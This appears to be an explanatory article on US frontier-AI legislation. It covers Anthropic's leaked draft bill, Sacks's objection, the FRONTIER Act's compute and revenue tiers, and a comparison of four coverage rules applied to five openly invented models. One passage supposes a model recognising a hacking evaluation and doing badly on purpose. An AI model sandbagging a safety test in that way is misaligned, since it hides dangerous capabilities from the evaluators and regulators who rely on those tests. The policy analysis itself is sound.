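The proposal became controversial on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks criticized the bill's scope the next day and again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes reports that Sacks thought the rules would give well-funded laboratories a competitive advantage, because they could absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers.

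This objection is mostly wrong about the June framework. The size test would exempt a start-up with $100 million in AI revenue and a $300 million research budget, even if it trained a model with 10^26 operations. EconoTimes' account of the objection doesn't mention this test. Sacks has a better case about the long term, because more software companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as they build AI into their products. To be covered, they would still have to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, but that costs only about $10 million at Clark's 2024 prices.

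Sacks's objection to the bill itself depends on whether its text kept the size test. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". This suggests that the draft keeps the test, but Cimino also says it leaves out some of what Anthropic wants. If the test is missing, Sacks is right that the bill would reach small firms.

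Safety advocates attacked the bill for the opposite reason, and the compute threshold wasn't their main concern. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

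Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider how severe a model's potential harm must be before the government can act. The June framework was more cautious than the leaked bill, recommending that Congress override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

### How the FRONTIER Act draws its lines

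Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill uses compute to decide which companies it covers, then revenue and spending to decide how much each must do.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
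| Large | Also $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and federal registration |
| Very large | $5 billion and $10 billion on the same two measures | Also continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The top tier would include roughly five companies. The first tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would still have to report incidents. An earlier discussion draft relied on revenue alone and would have exempted such a laboratory. The spending test counts money regardless of how a company's accountants classify it, which makes the test harder to avoid.

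The bill counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only inside a company.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would cover different companies. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but had little revenue and a research budget of $400 million, the FRONTIER Act would cover it and Anthropic's framework would not. The reverse would be true for a company with $5 billion in AI revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

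The bill seems to let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the number of covered companies small as training runs grow, but would not address dangerous models that need less compute. The bill would also override the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. If California then found in its yearly review that 10^26 was too high, the state might no longer be able to act on that finding.

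### Four rules applied to five models

The five models below are invented, but each resembles a real case. The last three developers each spend far less than $1 billion a year on research.

| Model | Training compute | Developer's AI revenue | Monthly users | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | 200 million | Finds and exploits new software flaws |
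| Efficient frontier model | 4 × 10^25 | $5 billion | 30 million | The same |
| Modified open-weight model | 8 × 10^24 | None | 5,000 | Skilled at hacking, with its safeguards removed |
| Small biological model | 5 × 10^22 | None | 300 | Designs hazardous genetic sequences |
| Companion chatbot | 2 × 10^24 | $60 million | 20 million | Encourages dependence in vulnerable users |

The first rule covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The second is the one in Anthropic's June framework. The third requires every developer to test its models for dangerous skills in biology and hacking before release, and covers the models that have those skills. The fourth covers any model with more than 10 million monthly users.

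| Model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 and company size | Capability tests | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Efficient frontier model | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Modified open-weight model | Missed | Missed | Caught only if whoever modified it tests it | Missed |
| Small biological model | Missed | Missed | Caught if the tests include biological design | Missed |
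| Companion chatbot | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Capability tests do best here, assuming developers run them honestly and well. If the efficient model recognised the hacking test and did badly on purpose, or its evaluators used too few tokens, the third rule would miss it, but the second would still catch it. However, the second rule's company-size test would exempt the same model if a start-up with $50 million in revenue had trained it.

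Modified models are hard to regulate under any rule. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, would make anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version. This would establish who is responsible, but it wouldn't help a regulator find someone who fine-tunes a model at home and shares it anonymously. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment removed them. A safety buffer based on the original developer's fine-tuning tests would be more practical.

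All five models are dangerous in some way, so the comparison doesn't show the burden on harmless ones. The user rule, for example, would also cover a popular translation app. Running AISI's hacking tasks on a million of the modified models that people share online would cost about $3.55 billion, at about $3,550 per model, and the biology tests would be extra. That supports Transformer's case for a cheap first filter, whether it uses compute, company size or both.

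Regulating any model that meets either the second or the fourth rule would cover three of the five models without any capability testing, but would miss the modified model and the biological one. Biden's old threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would also miss the biological one, which took only half that much compute to train. A rule based on training data, such as a duty to test any model trained on data about viruses that infect people, could cover it regardless of how much compute its developer used.
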